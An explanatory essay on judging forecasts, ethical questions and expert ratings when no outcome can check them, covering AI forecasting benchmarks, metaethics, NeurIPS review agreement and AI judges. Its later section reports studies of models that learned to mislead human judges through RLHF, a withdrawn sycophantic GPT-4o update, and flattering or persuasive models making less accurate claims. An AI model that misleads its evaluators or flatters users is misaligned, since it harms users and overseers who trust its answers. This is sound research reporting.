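Search engines also leak answers, because web pages change after their stated publication dates and today's search software ranks old pages using associations that formed later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, prominent results were about American politics, although the date became politically famous only with the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

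Finally, a model's training data may include events after its developer's stated cutoff. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, denied having information about a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer could have been a guess, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit in October. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

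The leaks make a good backtest score hard to interpret, though Paleka and colleagues don't prove that they raised any published score. Testing on events that haven't happened yet avoids all of these leaks.

### Checks that don't wait for the outcome

Some errors are visible as soon as a forecaster answers two related questions. The chance that people land on Mars by 2035 can't be lower than the chance that they land by 2030, and the chances that a bill passes and that it doesn't must add up to 100%. Forecasts of 60% that it passes and 55% that it doesn't are wrong by at least 15 percentage points in total, whatever happens to the bill. A forecaster who trusted both numbers would pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes and 55 pence for one worth £1 if it fails, and lose 15 pence to the seller either way.

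A logical consistency test never rejects a set of forecasts that are all correct, if the tester has the logic right. But it accepts many wrong ones, since a forecaster can give every event and its opposite a 50% chance without contradiction. Training a model to pass such tests could make its forecasts more consistent without teaching it anything more about the world.

Forecasts can also be compared with market prices. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a chance of about 70%. A forecast far from the price needs a good explanation, but sometimes there is one. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards the view that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the company's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts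 and were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has reason to choose a favourable example, but anyone who checked forecasts against the market that week would have rejected the better one.

A forecaster can game this check by copying the market price. ForecastBench, a live benchmark that FRI runs, gives many of its AI entrants a recent prediction-market price for each question. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it saw. Copying produces good forecasts as long as the market is accurate, but it adds no information beyond the price.

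*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compares 527 ForecastBench entries with market prices to measure what forecasters add. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest to doing better were an AI system from the company Cassi and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters.

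For questions that may not resolve for decades, organizers can score forecasters against one another, which researchers call *peer prediction*. In a version called reciprocal scoring, members of one team try to predict the median forecast of another skilled team, and organizers can reward them immediately. If they expect the other team to work carefully and honestly, their best guess is usually what their own careful work suggests. This method discourages careless and eccentric forecasts, but it can't detect a mistake that both teams make. It also gives forecasters a reason to ignore inside information, since the other team doesn't have it.

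Dražen Prelec of MIT proposed a partial remedy in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer, and an answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. If people expect 25% to say yes and 40% do, "yes" scores well even though it is the minority answer. Better-informed people can therefore score well by disagreeing with the majority. The method fails if everyone makes the same mistake or agrees in advance what to say. Shared mistakes are a particular concern with AI models, which are often trained in similar ways.

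### AI forecasters against experts

*Foresight Arena* (2026) recounts that in 2023, GPT-4 did not significantly beat a forecaster who assigned every event a 50% probability. The best AI systems now perform about as well as expert human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

The cleanest comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. It pits a team of ten expert forecasters, called Pros, against a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Both teams forecast the same future events, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means, for example, that the bots gave the actual outcome 49% when the Pros gave it 60%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages:

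| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the spring, Metaculus compared the Pro and bot teams on 99 questions, and the margin of error for the gap between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much noise, it would take about 840 questions for a real gap of 1.25 to reach two standard errors. The summer gap was even smaller, and confirming it would take about 600 times as many questions as the tournament had. Some individual Pros still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer.

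AI systems also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as a strict test.

ForecastBench provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so FRI had to estimate how they would do now. Good Judgment objects that they also worked largely alone and did little updating, while its own teams rely on discussion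 and updating. FRI acknowledged that its estimate grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

These results may not apply to conditional questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on those than on ordinary questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but still trailed the best superforecasters.

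### Forecasting scientific advances

AI models are also good at explaining science, but *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that this doesn't make them good at predicting scientific advances. The researchers wrote questions about 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and gave them to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main results cover advances after each model's training cutoff.

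When the models had to choose which of four approaches would solve a problem, GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they had to predict whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, with median errors from four months to more than two years.

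Some of this poor performance may come from how the researchers made the questions. They took published findings and altered some to create claims for which the answer was "no". One question was whether a certain type of drug would be shown, by December 2025, to strengthen the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That reasoning is usually sensible, but it failed here because the question came from a paper that had reported the finding. The date questions have a similar bias, because they cover only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly expected many such projects to take longer or fail would look too pessimistic.

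GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on yes-or-no questions about advances made before its cutoff, even though it could have learned about them in training. Its difficulty with these questions therefore isn't limited to advances made after the cutoff.

In a separate test on 100 advances in AI, people given the same background information as GPT-4o got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for the model. This suggests that the questions were at least partly predictable, although the advances had already happened and some participants may have remembered them despite instructions to skip any they recognized. The study is good evidence that recognizing how an advance could work is different from knowing whether and when it will happen. But GPT-4o is much older than the best current models, so the study doesn't show how well the newest systems forecast science.

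Human experts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. As an example, Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss would prove little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander points to many other misses, but they are not independent tests, because a single unexpectedly capable model can prove several forecasts wrong at once.

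## Do ethical and policy questions lack answers, or only cheap ways to check them?

We can check election forecasts against the result, but nothing comparable settles whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Some people think this is because the question has no right answer, while others think it has one but nobody has a practical way to find it.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If an answer exists but is hard to check, the city can pay for a trial, wait for results or look for better measurements. If no answer exists, a trial can't help, and the city needs a fair way to decide, such as a vote, or a way to compensate the people who lose. A council that confuses the two may commission traffic studies for years to settle a dispute about fairness, or hold a vote on a factual question, such as whether buses will run faster.

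A question can have an answer even if no one can ever find evidence for it. For example, Julius Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head when he died.

### Taking the advice apart

The case for a congestion charge combines at least three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What could check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic will fall by 15% within a year | Counting cars | Why traffic fell |
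| The charge will cause the fall | Comparing traffic with and without the charge | Whether another city would see the same effect |
| The gains justify the losses | No measurement | How much each group's gain or loss should count |

People can score the forecast after a year, like any other. The causal claim is harder to check, because traffic might have fallen anyway if fuel prices rose or a large employer moved away. Stockholm came close to running an experiment. It charged drivers from January to July 2006, stopped, and began again permanently in August 2007. Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth, rose most of the way back when the trial ended, and fell by about a fifth again when the charge returned. Fuel prices might explain one of these changes, but they are unlikely to explain all three.

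The economist Gabriel Kreindler tested a related policy on about 500 commuters in Bangalore. He gave some of them money and deducted a charge when they drove at busy times, and they shifted their journeys. But 500 people can't noticeably change a city's traffic, so he had to use a model to estimate the effect of charging everyone, and he concluded that commuters would gain little. A trial can therefore test part of a causal claim while the rest still depends on assumptions.

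Now suppose everyone accepts the predicted effects. The charge saves 20,000 bus passengers time worth 75p a day each, or £15,000 in total. It costs 1,000 night workers, who have no bus, £10 a day each, or £10,000 in total. If every pound counts equally, and we ignore what the city does with the money, the gains exceed the losses. But £10 usually matters more to someone on a low income. UK Treasury guidance has suggested a formula that multiplies the losses of a person on half the median income by about 2.5. If the night workers earn half the median and the passengers earn the median, the workers' loss counts as about £25,000 and the charge looks like a mistake. Any multiplier above 1.5 would make the losses larger than the gains.

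Surveys can help estimate how much an extra pound improves people's lives at different incomes, but they can't show whether the city should maximize total well-being, give extra priority to the worst off, or refuse to impose a serious loss on anyone to provide small gains to many. The city could exempt the night workers, which might end the dispute, but that would change the policy.

In September 2006 Stockholm's residents voted narrowly to keep the congestion charge, while most voters opposed it in the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes. Both groups had lived through the same trial. Self-interest probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it.

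### Do wicked problems have a test?

*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls problems of this kind "wicked". A wicked problem has no ultimate test, because the effects of a policy keep spreading and may later outweigh the benefits that people first saw. A chess problem is "tame" by comparison, because the player can tell when they have solved it. Planners also can't experiment freely, since a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then restore the old neighbourhood if it works badly.

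These problems make checking difficult or incomplete, but they don't show that there is nothing to check. A drug may also have effects that appear decades after a trial ends, and those effects are real even though the trial missed them. Rittel and Webber separately claim that a pluralistic society has "no objective definition of equity" and that policies can't be meaningfully correct or false. This is a claim about whether an answer exists, and it would matter even if planners could predict every effect.

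Since 1973, researchers have found ways to check more of the effects. Some aid organizations used to charge a small fee for mosquito nets because they expected people to neglect free ones. Economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas randomly varied the price at clinics in Kenya. Women who got a free net were no less likely to use it than those who paid, and raising the price from nothing to 60 US cents cut demand by 60 percentage points. Both sides of the dispute over fees wanted to prevent malaria, so the result was directly relevant to it.

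A trial is less decisive when people want different things from a policy. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. About two years later, researchers found that insurance had reduced depression by about 30% and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. They found no significant improvement in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. Supporters and opponents of expanding Medicaid both cited the study. They disagreed partly about whether insurance should mainly improve physical health or protect people from financial ruin, and the lottery results couldn't settle that question.

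Rittel and Webber's point about irreversible projects applies less to some policies than to others. Stockholm could switch its congestion charge off and learn from the result, which a city can't do with a new motorway.

### What would make a moral answer right?

Whether weighing gains and losses has a right answer is a question for *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports how 1,024 philosophers answered a question about the main positions in the survey's latest round, in 2020. They could choose more than one position, and 18% gave some other answer.

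| Position | What makes a moral answer right | What could serve as a check | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | Moral facts that don't reduce to natural facts | Arguments and judgments about cases | 27% |
| Naturalist realism | Natural facts, for example about well-being | Measurement, once people know which facts matter | 32% |
| Constructivism | What people would accept after ideal reasoning | Whether they reasoned correctly | 21% |
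| Expressivism | No independent fact, because moral claims express attitudes | Consistency and the facts behind the attitude | 11% |
| Error theory | Nothing, because moral claims are false | Only the factual assumptions | 5% |

On a simpler question, 62% favoured moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks, and 26% favoured anti-realism. These figures don't measure the chance that realism is true, because nobody knows how often a majority of philosophers is right about such questions.

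In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that most people are already committed to objective moral truths. He borrows a joke about a child who is glad to hate spinach, because "if I liked it, I would have eaten it, and it's yucky!" The joke works because spinach wouldn't be yucky to a child who liked it. But a similar remark isn't funny when someone says they are glad they didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because they would have accepted slavery, which is wrong. Most people think slavery would be wrong even if they approved of it. Enoch concedes that this shows only what people take morality to be, since many religious beliefs would pass the same test.

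He therefore needs a further argument that the objective truths exist, and Enoch (2011), in *Taking Morality Seriously*, offers one based on deliberation. Scientists believe in electrons because they need them to explain what they observe. Enoch argues that people are similarly justified in believing that some answers about what to do are better than others, because they can't seriously deliberate without assuming so. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, rejects the analogy. One reason to doubt it is that electrons have to exist to explain anything, while people might deliberate well even if their belief that there is a right answer is false.

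Derek Parfit, another non-naturalist, imagined a man who cares about his future in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this choice was plainly irrational, even if the man was fully informed and his preferences were consistent. If Parfit is right, some facts about what people have reason to do don't depend on what they want.

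The constructivist Sharon Street replies that such a man would be very strange but needn't be making a mistake. On her view, what someone has reason to do follows from their own values. A person can still be wrong about their reasons, by misunderstanding the facts or failing to see what their values imply, but no standard outside those values can show that the values are mistaken.

John Rawls described a procedure that many philosophers use, whether or not they are constructivists. To reach *reflective equilibrium*, a person adjusts general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Suppose an adviser believes that drivers should pay for the delay they cause, but also that it would be wrong to charge a night cleaner who has no bus. The adviser might revise the principle to exempt anyone without a good alternative. That would also exempt a millionaire who lives far from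 a station, so the adviser might add a condition about income. Other people can check each step for contradictions. But two people who start from different judgments may reach different equilibria, and the procedure provides no way to choose between them.

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed with realists that moral claims are meant to describe objective facts. He thought there were no such facts, because a fact that by itself gave everyone a reason to act, whatever they wanted, would be unlike anything else in the universe. An error theorist can still check whether a charge would reduce traffic or serve a goal the city has chosen, but on this view no check can show that the city morally ought to choose that goal.

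Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, thought that calling a charge unfair expresses an attitude towards it. But he also wanted to explain why people sensibly speak of moral truth and mistakes. People can admit that their attitude might change if they knew more, were less biased or paid closer attention to those affected. On Blackburn's view, an attitude can be checked against such improvements, although deciding what counts as an improvement is itself a moral judgment.

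None of these positions alone settles whether the city's question has an answer. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, points out that realism is only the view that some objective moral truths exist, so a realist can believe that slavery is objectively wrong and still doubt that there is an exact right weight for a night worker's £10. A constructivist may think that the question does have an answer if the residents' values, properly thought through, all support the same one.

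### Does disagreement show that there are no answers?

Moral disagreement does not prove that nothing is good or bad by nature, though people have long argued that it does. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) traces a version of the argument to the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Enoch gives the example of slavery, which many ancient Greeks accepted and people today condemn. The simplest reply is that the Greeks were wrong about slavery.

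A better version of the argument from disagreement is based on why people disagree. If moral opinions reflected an objective truth, one might expect people to converge on it, as they have on the shape of the Earth. Wide disagreement across cultures and centuries may fit better with the idea that moral opinions reflect different ways of life.

Realists reply that moral disagreement has other explanations. Two people may disagree about capital punishment because only one of them thinks it deters murder, and they might agree if they had the same facts. Self-interest can also distort judgment, as it probably did in Stockholm's suburbs. But these explanations don't cover every dispute. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) criticizes attempts to explain disagreements away, including the suggestion that the people involved really share moral values. That suggestion is hard to defend when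 two people accept every figure about the congestion charge and still disagree.

How much people disagree also depends on the question. In the PhilPapers survey, 82% of philosophers thought first-trimester abortion permissible in ordinary circumstances and 75% thought capital punishment impermissible. But 48% thought it permissible to eat meat, and 45% favoured vegetarianism or veganism. Philosophers also split 38% to 42% on whether abstract objects such as numbers exist, but that doesn't show that the question lacks an answer. They also disagree about whether disagreement undermines realism, so anyone who thinks that lasting disagreement rules out a right answer would have to conclude that this question has no right answer either.

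Disagreement will persist if there are no answers, but also if there are answers that nobody can check, so it does little to show which is true. It is better evidence that people's methods for answering moral questions are unreliable, because if those questions have answers, at least one of two people who contradict each other must be wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the methods are reliable, since whole societies once agreed that slavery was acceptable.

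An argument from evolution challenges those methods more directly. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, describes how Street and Richard Joyce use it to argue that moral beliefs are systematically unjustified if realism is true. Natural selection favoured attitudes that helped people survive and reproduce, such as the belief that parents should care for their children. If moral truths are independent of those attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the two to match. Caring for children helps them survive whether or not their parents perceive moral truths, which counts against the realist reply that evolution favoured people who perceived such truths.

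One form of this worry is that moral facts can't cause anything, so people have no way of detecting them. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, replies that none of the main theories of knowledge requires a causal connection, and argues that if there are moral truths, people know some of them. This is a good reply to the claim that moral knowledge is impossible, but it is less help to a city council that needs a way to tell which of its members' conflicting beliefs count as knowledge.

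### Can anyone tell who is good at ethics?

When people can't check an answer, they often look for an expert with a good record. In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains why this is hard in ethics. Anyone can find out which of two weather apps is more reliable by going outside to see whether it is raining. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give conflicting moral advice, people have to use their own moral judgment to decide who is right, and that isn't an independent check. Pierson adds that people with poor judgment will tend to choose advisers who share it, while someone with a terrible sense of direction can still tell which guide gets them to the station.

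Qualifications don't reliably identify moral experts. Singer proposed that moral experts reason well, understand moral concepts, know the main ethical theories, are well informed and have time to think. McGrath objects that attentive undergraduates would qualify after an introductory course. Many professors meet the criteria far better and still contradict one another, so some of them must be wrong. Cholbi argues that the criteria for moral expertise depend on which moral theory one accepts. For example, a utilitarian might look for someone good at predicting consequences, while a Kantian might look for someone good at judging whether everyone could act on the same principle.

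McGrath thinks moral experts are harder to identify than other experts, but not impossible, because ethics provides some feedback, such as unrest in an unjust society. She also suggests that people can use their own changes of mind. If two friends have often disagreed and one has usually adopted the other's view after reflection, the one who changed their mind has some reason to defer in the next dispute. But a friend who was persuasive without being right would have the same record.

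Another suggestion is to look for people who were ahead of their time. Jeremy Bentham argued that animal suffering matters and John Stuart Mill argued for women's rights, and McGrath accepts that such successes count in favour of their utilitarian approach. But scoring reformers the way we score forecasters also requires a list of the reforms that failed or that later generations rejected. Many early twentieth-century reformers supported eugenics, and they too thought they were ahead of their time. The scores would also depend on today's opinions. In 1700, opponents of slavery would have scored badly.

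We can also check advice by what happens to the people who follow it. If an adviser's clients often repair their friendships, that is a reason to trust the adviser's views on friendship. This check works poorly when doing the right thing harms the person who does it. An employee who reports a dangerous fault and loses their job may still have received good advice.

McGrath has also used doubts about moral experts to raise a puzzle for moral realism. If there are moral facts, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should be as reasonable as deferring to a geographer. Yet it seems odd to become a vegetarian only because someone else says eating meat is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains this oddness without rejecting moral facts. The person who defers usually has the same information as the other person and is in as good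 a position to judge, and it would be just as odd for a mathematician to defer to another of equal ability. The paper also argues that the puzzle affects any view on which moral answers don't depend on whom one asks, including Korsgaard's constructivism.

We can find some errors without a track record. If a person's verdict on two cases changes when their order is reversed, something irrelevant has influenced the judgment. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* reviews evidence about such influences. As with forecasts, though, consistent answers can still be wrong.

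### How would anyone recognize philosophical progress?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety and decision theory, asks what would count as a good method for answering philosophical questions. Forethought, a research organization, interviewed him about whether people need to settle this before they can trust AI systems on crucial questions about the long-run future. Dai has written that problems about values seem to require a breakthrough, an account of the right way to deliberate convincing enough that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

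Universal agreement would be easy to observe, but it could also come from persuasion. An AI system that was good at arguing might convince everyone of a mistaken method, removing the disagreement that could have exposed the mistake. Forethought has discussed a related difficulty in another interview, which is that anyone judging whether an AI system is better than any human at philosophy would have to evaluate work beyond their own level.

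Philosophy has one fairly quick check, the counterexample. Many philosophers long thought knowledge was justified true belief. Suppose someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true, and they have a good reason for it, but most people wouldn't say they know the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind, which take a few minutes to read and are among the clearest examples of progress in philosophy. Even so, 24% of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards the old definition, and those who rejected it were divided over whether another definition would work. A counterexample can refute a general claim, but only for people who share the judgment about the case, and it doesn't show which claim should replace it.

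David Chalmers says in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* that there is obviously some progress, and that the better question is why there isn't more. Part of a plausible answer is that philosophers lack a shared way to check their answers. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog considers this the biggest obstacle to AI systems doing philosophy, but thinks they may do good work anyway. People could test an AI system's reasoning on questions where they know the answer, and ask it to find contradictions and overlooked objections they can confirm themselves. Success would be a reason to take its other arguments seriously. It would be weaker evidence about how much a night worker's £10 should count, because skill at finding contradictions might not carry over to choosing between two consistent answers.

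## How reliable is judgment when no other check exists?

People often rely on someone's judgment because they have no better check. An editor decides whether a short story is good, and a senior doctor decides whether a junior colleague gave sensible advice. People usually test how reliable such a judge is by asking a second judge to assess the same work and seeing whether the two agree.

### Agreement and accuracy

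Suppose two teachers each pass 90 of the same 100 essays. If both had picked essays at random, they would still both pass about 81 and both fail about one, so they would agree on 82. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases where the raters agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If the teachers agree on 92 essays, kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), which is about 0.56.

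Raters can agree closely enough to have a high kappa and still be wrong. Doctors once agreed that stress and acid caused most stomach ulcers, until researchers found that a bacterium was usually responsible. When every question has one right answer, disagreement sets a minimum error rate. Two raters who disagree on 20% of questions must be wrong at least 10% of the time on average. Their error rate could be much higher, because they may both be wrong on the questions where they agree.

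Written rules don't always produce agreement. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. The rate of agreement can't show whether the inspectors learned to spot more hazards or only to copy one another.

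Physicians also disagree about medical answers. For HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians judged whether AI models' answers to health questions met criteria such as sending a patient to emergency care when necessary. On five of seven themes, OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more closely than the average physician agreed with the other physicians. The model could evidently predict physicians' judgments, but the comparison doesn't show whether patients who followed the approved answers would have been better off.

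### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, has twice tested its own reviewers. In 2014 its programme chairs chose 170 of 1,678 submissions and sent each to two separate committees, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021. Neither committee knew that another was reviewing the same paper. These were their decisions on 882 papers:

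| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The committees agreed on 679 papers, or 77%. They would have agreed on about 65% by chance, because both rejected most papers. Kappa is therefore (0.770 − 0.649)/(1 − 0.649), or about 0.35. The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, kappa falls to 0.31.

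One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, so rerunning the process would have replaced about half the accepted papers. The 2014 result was almost the same, although submissions grew more than fivefold in between.

Some of these papers could reasonably have gone either way. Counting disagreements as agreements when a committee had marked its decision as borderline lowers the disagreement rate from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite decisions. An author who received one of those rejections would have had no sign that other reviewers might favor accepting the paper.

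The committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, with only three in common. Chance alone would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary.

More reviewers would help if their errors were independent. The two committees' average final scores had a correlation (r) of 0.59. A standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), predicts that committees twice as large would have a correlation of about 0.74. But adding reviewers can't remove the effect of a preference they all share, such as a taste for fashionable topics.

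These results don't show which committee was right. In four cases, one committee accepted a paper but the conference rejected it because of what the organizers considered a fatal flaw. Outsiders can check whether such a flaw exists. For most of the other papers, there was only a difference of opinion about how much the work mattered. About a third of the time, even co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better.

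Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with later citations as an outside check. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which weakens any correlation, and citations measure attention rather than truth. Still, the result is consistent with the committees' failure to agree on the best papers.

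### How much of a preference can people write down?

If experts could write down what they look for, other people or programs could apply the same standard. Spangher and colleagues tested how far this is possible in seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 317 million existing judgments on 2.8 million texts and divided them into 42 prediction tasks. The judgments include maintainers' decisions to merge code, conferences' decisions to accept papers, editors' choices for a homepage, and readers' votes on jokes.

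For each task, the researchers tried to predict people's choices with three models. The first used only features a program could calculate. The second also used criteria written in words, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which an AI judge applied to each text. The third could also learn directly from the texts and people's choices. If the third predicts better than the second, people's preferences depend on something the written criteria miss. The researchers compare this with *tacit knowledge*, which people share but struggle to put into words.

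They score each model by how often it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing scores 0.5. On stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts, the second model scored 0.665 and the third 0.792. The written criteria and programs therefore captured

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

of what the third model could predict about readers' votes.

The written criteria and programs captured at least 85% overall in each of coding, mathematics, journalism and law, though they left more than a quarter unexplained in some coding and mathematics tasks. They captured less in humour, fiction and peer review. For academic papers, the figures were 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. When the second and third models chose different papers as the more highly cited, the third was right 4.4 times as often as the second.

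The unexplained part also tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. It was zero for editors' lists of the best short fiction and large for votes by ordinary readers.

Programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of the predictable preference, depending on the task. The programs include real checks, such as whether code runs, but also surface checks, such as text length, so these percentages don't measure how much of a work's quality a program can verify. One of the most useful programs for fiction estimated the plot's shape partly from paragraph breaks. A writer could easily game that check without improving the plot.

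In mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer a questioner would accept, scoring at most 0.55. Written criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" scored about 0.65. Perhaps most of the answers were correct, so questioners chose between them by clarity. Either way, predicting which answer people will accept is a different task from finding the right one.

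What the criteria missed may not all be tacit. On the Reddit stories, the third model's score fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as the researchers removed features unrelated to quality. At 0.73, written criteria would account for about 72% of the predictable preference instead of 57%. The researchers also took their criteria from existing lists or from AI models, and no expert in any of the fields wrote new ones for the study.

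On news homepages, the AI judge's criteria added almost nothing to the programs' predictions of which articles editors would place prominently. But people could explain roughly 69% to 90% of the placements afterwards with familiar news values such as timeliness and conflict. Explaining a decision is easier than predicting it, so this doesn't prove that the editors' standards can be written down, but it does suggest that some of the gap comes from the AI judge. Spangher and colleagues say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds.

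### Answers that persuade

Judges can also accept a wrong answer because it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models before and after training on human preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but the training rewarded answers that people approved of, including some that were wrong.

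Those models are now old, but the problem has also appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Tests with users had looked positive before the release. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and their vague impression turned out to be a better check than the measurements, to which OpenAI had given more weight.

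Later in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger persuasion study in *Science*, in which nearly 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions up to 27%. The methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' factual claims less accurate, so a listener who judged the models by how convincing they were would have favoured some of the less accurate ones. The researchers deliberately made these models persuasive, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect.

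Moral advice is harder to check than a factual judgment because usually no one can measure its error later. People's ratings of the advice are easy to mistake for evidence that it is correct. In 2025 Danica Dillon and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings are good evidence that people like the model's advice, but they don't establish that it is better. That depends partly on whether the dilemmas have right answers, and the participants had no independent way to find them.

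People can approve of an answer that is incorrect. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. Some read an argument for the sacrifice and others an argument against it, and both groups tended to move towards the advice they had read. If the dilemma has a right answer, the advice moved one group away from it. Most participants thought they would have made the same judgment without the advice.

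Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more. Such advice may satisfy someone who wants an easy conscience, but that person's rating is little evidence of whether they treated the other person fairly.

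### AI models as judges

Model judges are cheap, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In a 2023 study of chatbot answers by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. In GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test of harder professional work across 44 occupations, an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, slightly less than the 71% agreement between two experts.

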